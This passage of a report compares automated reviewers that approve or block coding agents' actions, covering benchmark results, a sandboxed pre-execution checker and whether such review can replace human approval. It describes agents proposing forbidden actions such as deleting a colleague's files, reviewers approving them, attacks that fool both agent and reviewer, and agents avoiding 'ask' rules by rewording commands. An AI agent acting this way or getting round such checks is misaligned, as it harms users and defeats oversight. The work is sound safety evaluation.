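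The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only the user's own files, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions refused, original request | Permitted actions refused, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
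| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The results for the original requests look very poor largely because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or the tools' output, so no reviewer could have known it from the text. More capable reviewing models didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

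When the agents attempted the tasks again with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. A firm may therefore prevent more mistakes by stating the limits clearly at the start than by improving the reviewer. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would have to think of them in advance.

Codex's reviewer didn't always enforce the limits, even when they were stated. In one run, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because they seemed reversible or small. It treated reversibility as a substitute for permission, but having a backup of a colleague's files doesn't mean the agent is allowed to delete them.

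### Effects hidden behind a command

A reviewer that reads only a command may also miss what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Their system, Caper, lets the reviewer see the effects before they become permanent:

1. It copies the agent's working environment and turns off the network.
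2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the program read and which connections it attempted.
3. The automated reviewer compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the copy and tells the agent why.

With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no reviewer. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the share fell to 6.9%. Each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 2% of those. Both reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures compare the two designs and don't measure the product Anthropic sells.

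Caper can't help with the actions that most need a reviewer. A test run of a payment sends the money if it reaches the bank, and if the disabled network stops it, the run shows little more than the payment call itself. Wu and colleagues also didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it, for example by writing a program that delays its harm until after the test run. They still recommend human review for high-stakes actions.

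### Does an automated reviewer count as approval?

IMDA, OWASP and the six cybersecurity agencies all recommend approval by a person, so an automated reviewer doesn't satisfy their recommendations as written. Meta's rule also accepts another reliable means of validation, but Meta doesn't specify how reliable it has to be. The practical dispute is whether an automated reviewer serves the purpose of human approval well enough to replace the person.

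The best argument for automated reviewers is that people's attention fades. Over a long session, the testers' catch rate fell while auto mode's stayed level. An automated reviewer can also check thousands of calls a day, leaving a person free to study the few that matter. Willison, who has long criticized defenses based on detection, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

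An automated reviewer pays constant attention, but its decisions can still be inconsistent. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Anthropic compared auto mode with people who were clicking through requests while doing other work. Nobody has compared it with an owner who phones the printer and so has evidence that can't be found in the transcript.

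One objection to automated reviewers is that they may share the agent's weaknesses. If attacks fool an agent 10% of the time and the reviewer independently misses 10% of the resulting calls, 1% of attacks succeed, but if the same texts fool both, 10% succeed. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer.

Developers reply that the reviewer has a different task from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish its work may treat an approval request as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic also keeps most of the attacker's text away from its classifier. Both measures should make it less common for the agent and the reviewer to make the same mistake, but neither helps when the reviewer can't see the evidence it needs.

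Adaptive attackers are a greater problem. An attacker can practice against a copy of a popular product, and an attack that works once may work on many customers. The limits on repeated blocks help, but twenty is a high limit. If the miss rate were 7%, as it was for Apollo's attacks, and errors were independent, a hijacked agent would have a 20% chance of getting at least one harmful call through in three attempts and a 77% chance in twenty. People can also be deceived, but an attacker can't rehearse against a particular owner thousands of times.

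Accountability is harder to transfer to an automated reviewer. If an employee approves a fraudulent payment, the firm can ask why and change how that person works. An automated reviewer can record its reasons, but it can't bear the loss or answer to the customer. Defenders of automated review can fairly reply that a person who clicks "approve" by reflex is hardly making a decision either, and that the firm remains responsible for the reviewer it chose. The second point is less convincing when the reviewer is on by default, since many users will never have chosen it.

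A person's approval both catches mistakes and tells the agent what the person wants. The evidence suggests that an automated reviewer catches mistakes better than a hurried person does. But it can't determine what the user wants unless the user has already stated the limits, as the case of the colleague's deleted files shows. An automated reviewer can therefore handle most routine approvals, but a person still needs to approve any irreversible action that the user never specifically requested.

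Anthropic's March article described auto mode as no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August the company still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users can enforce this with "ask" rules, which apply before the classifier and request approval even in auto mode. According to Anthropic, a simple rule matches only the start of a command, so the agent can avoid the request by writing the same command differently. Users who need a more reliable check have to add a program that inspects the whole command.
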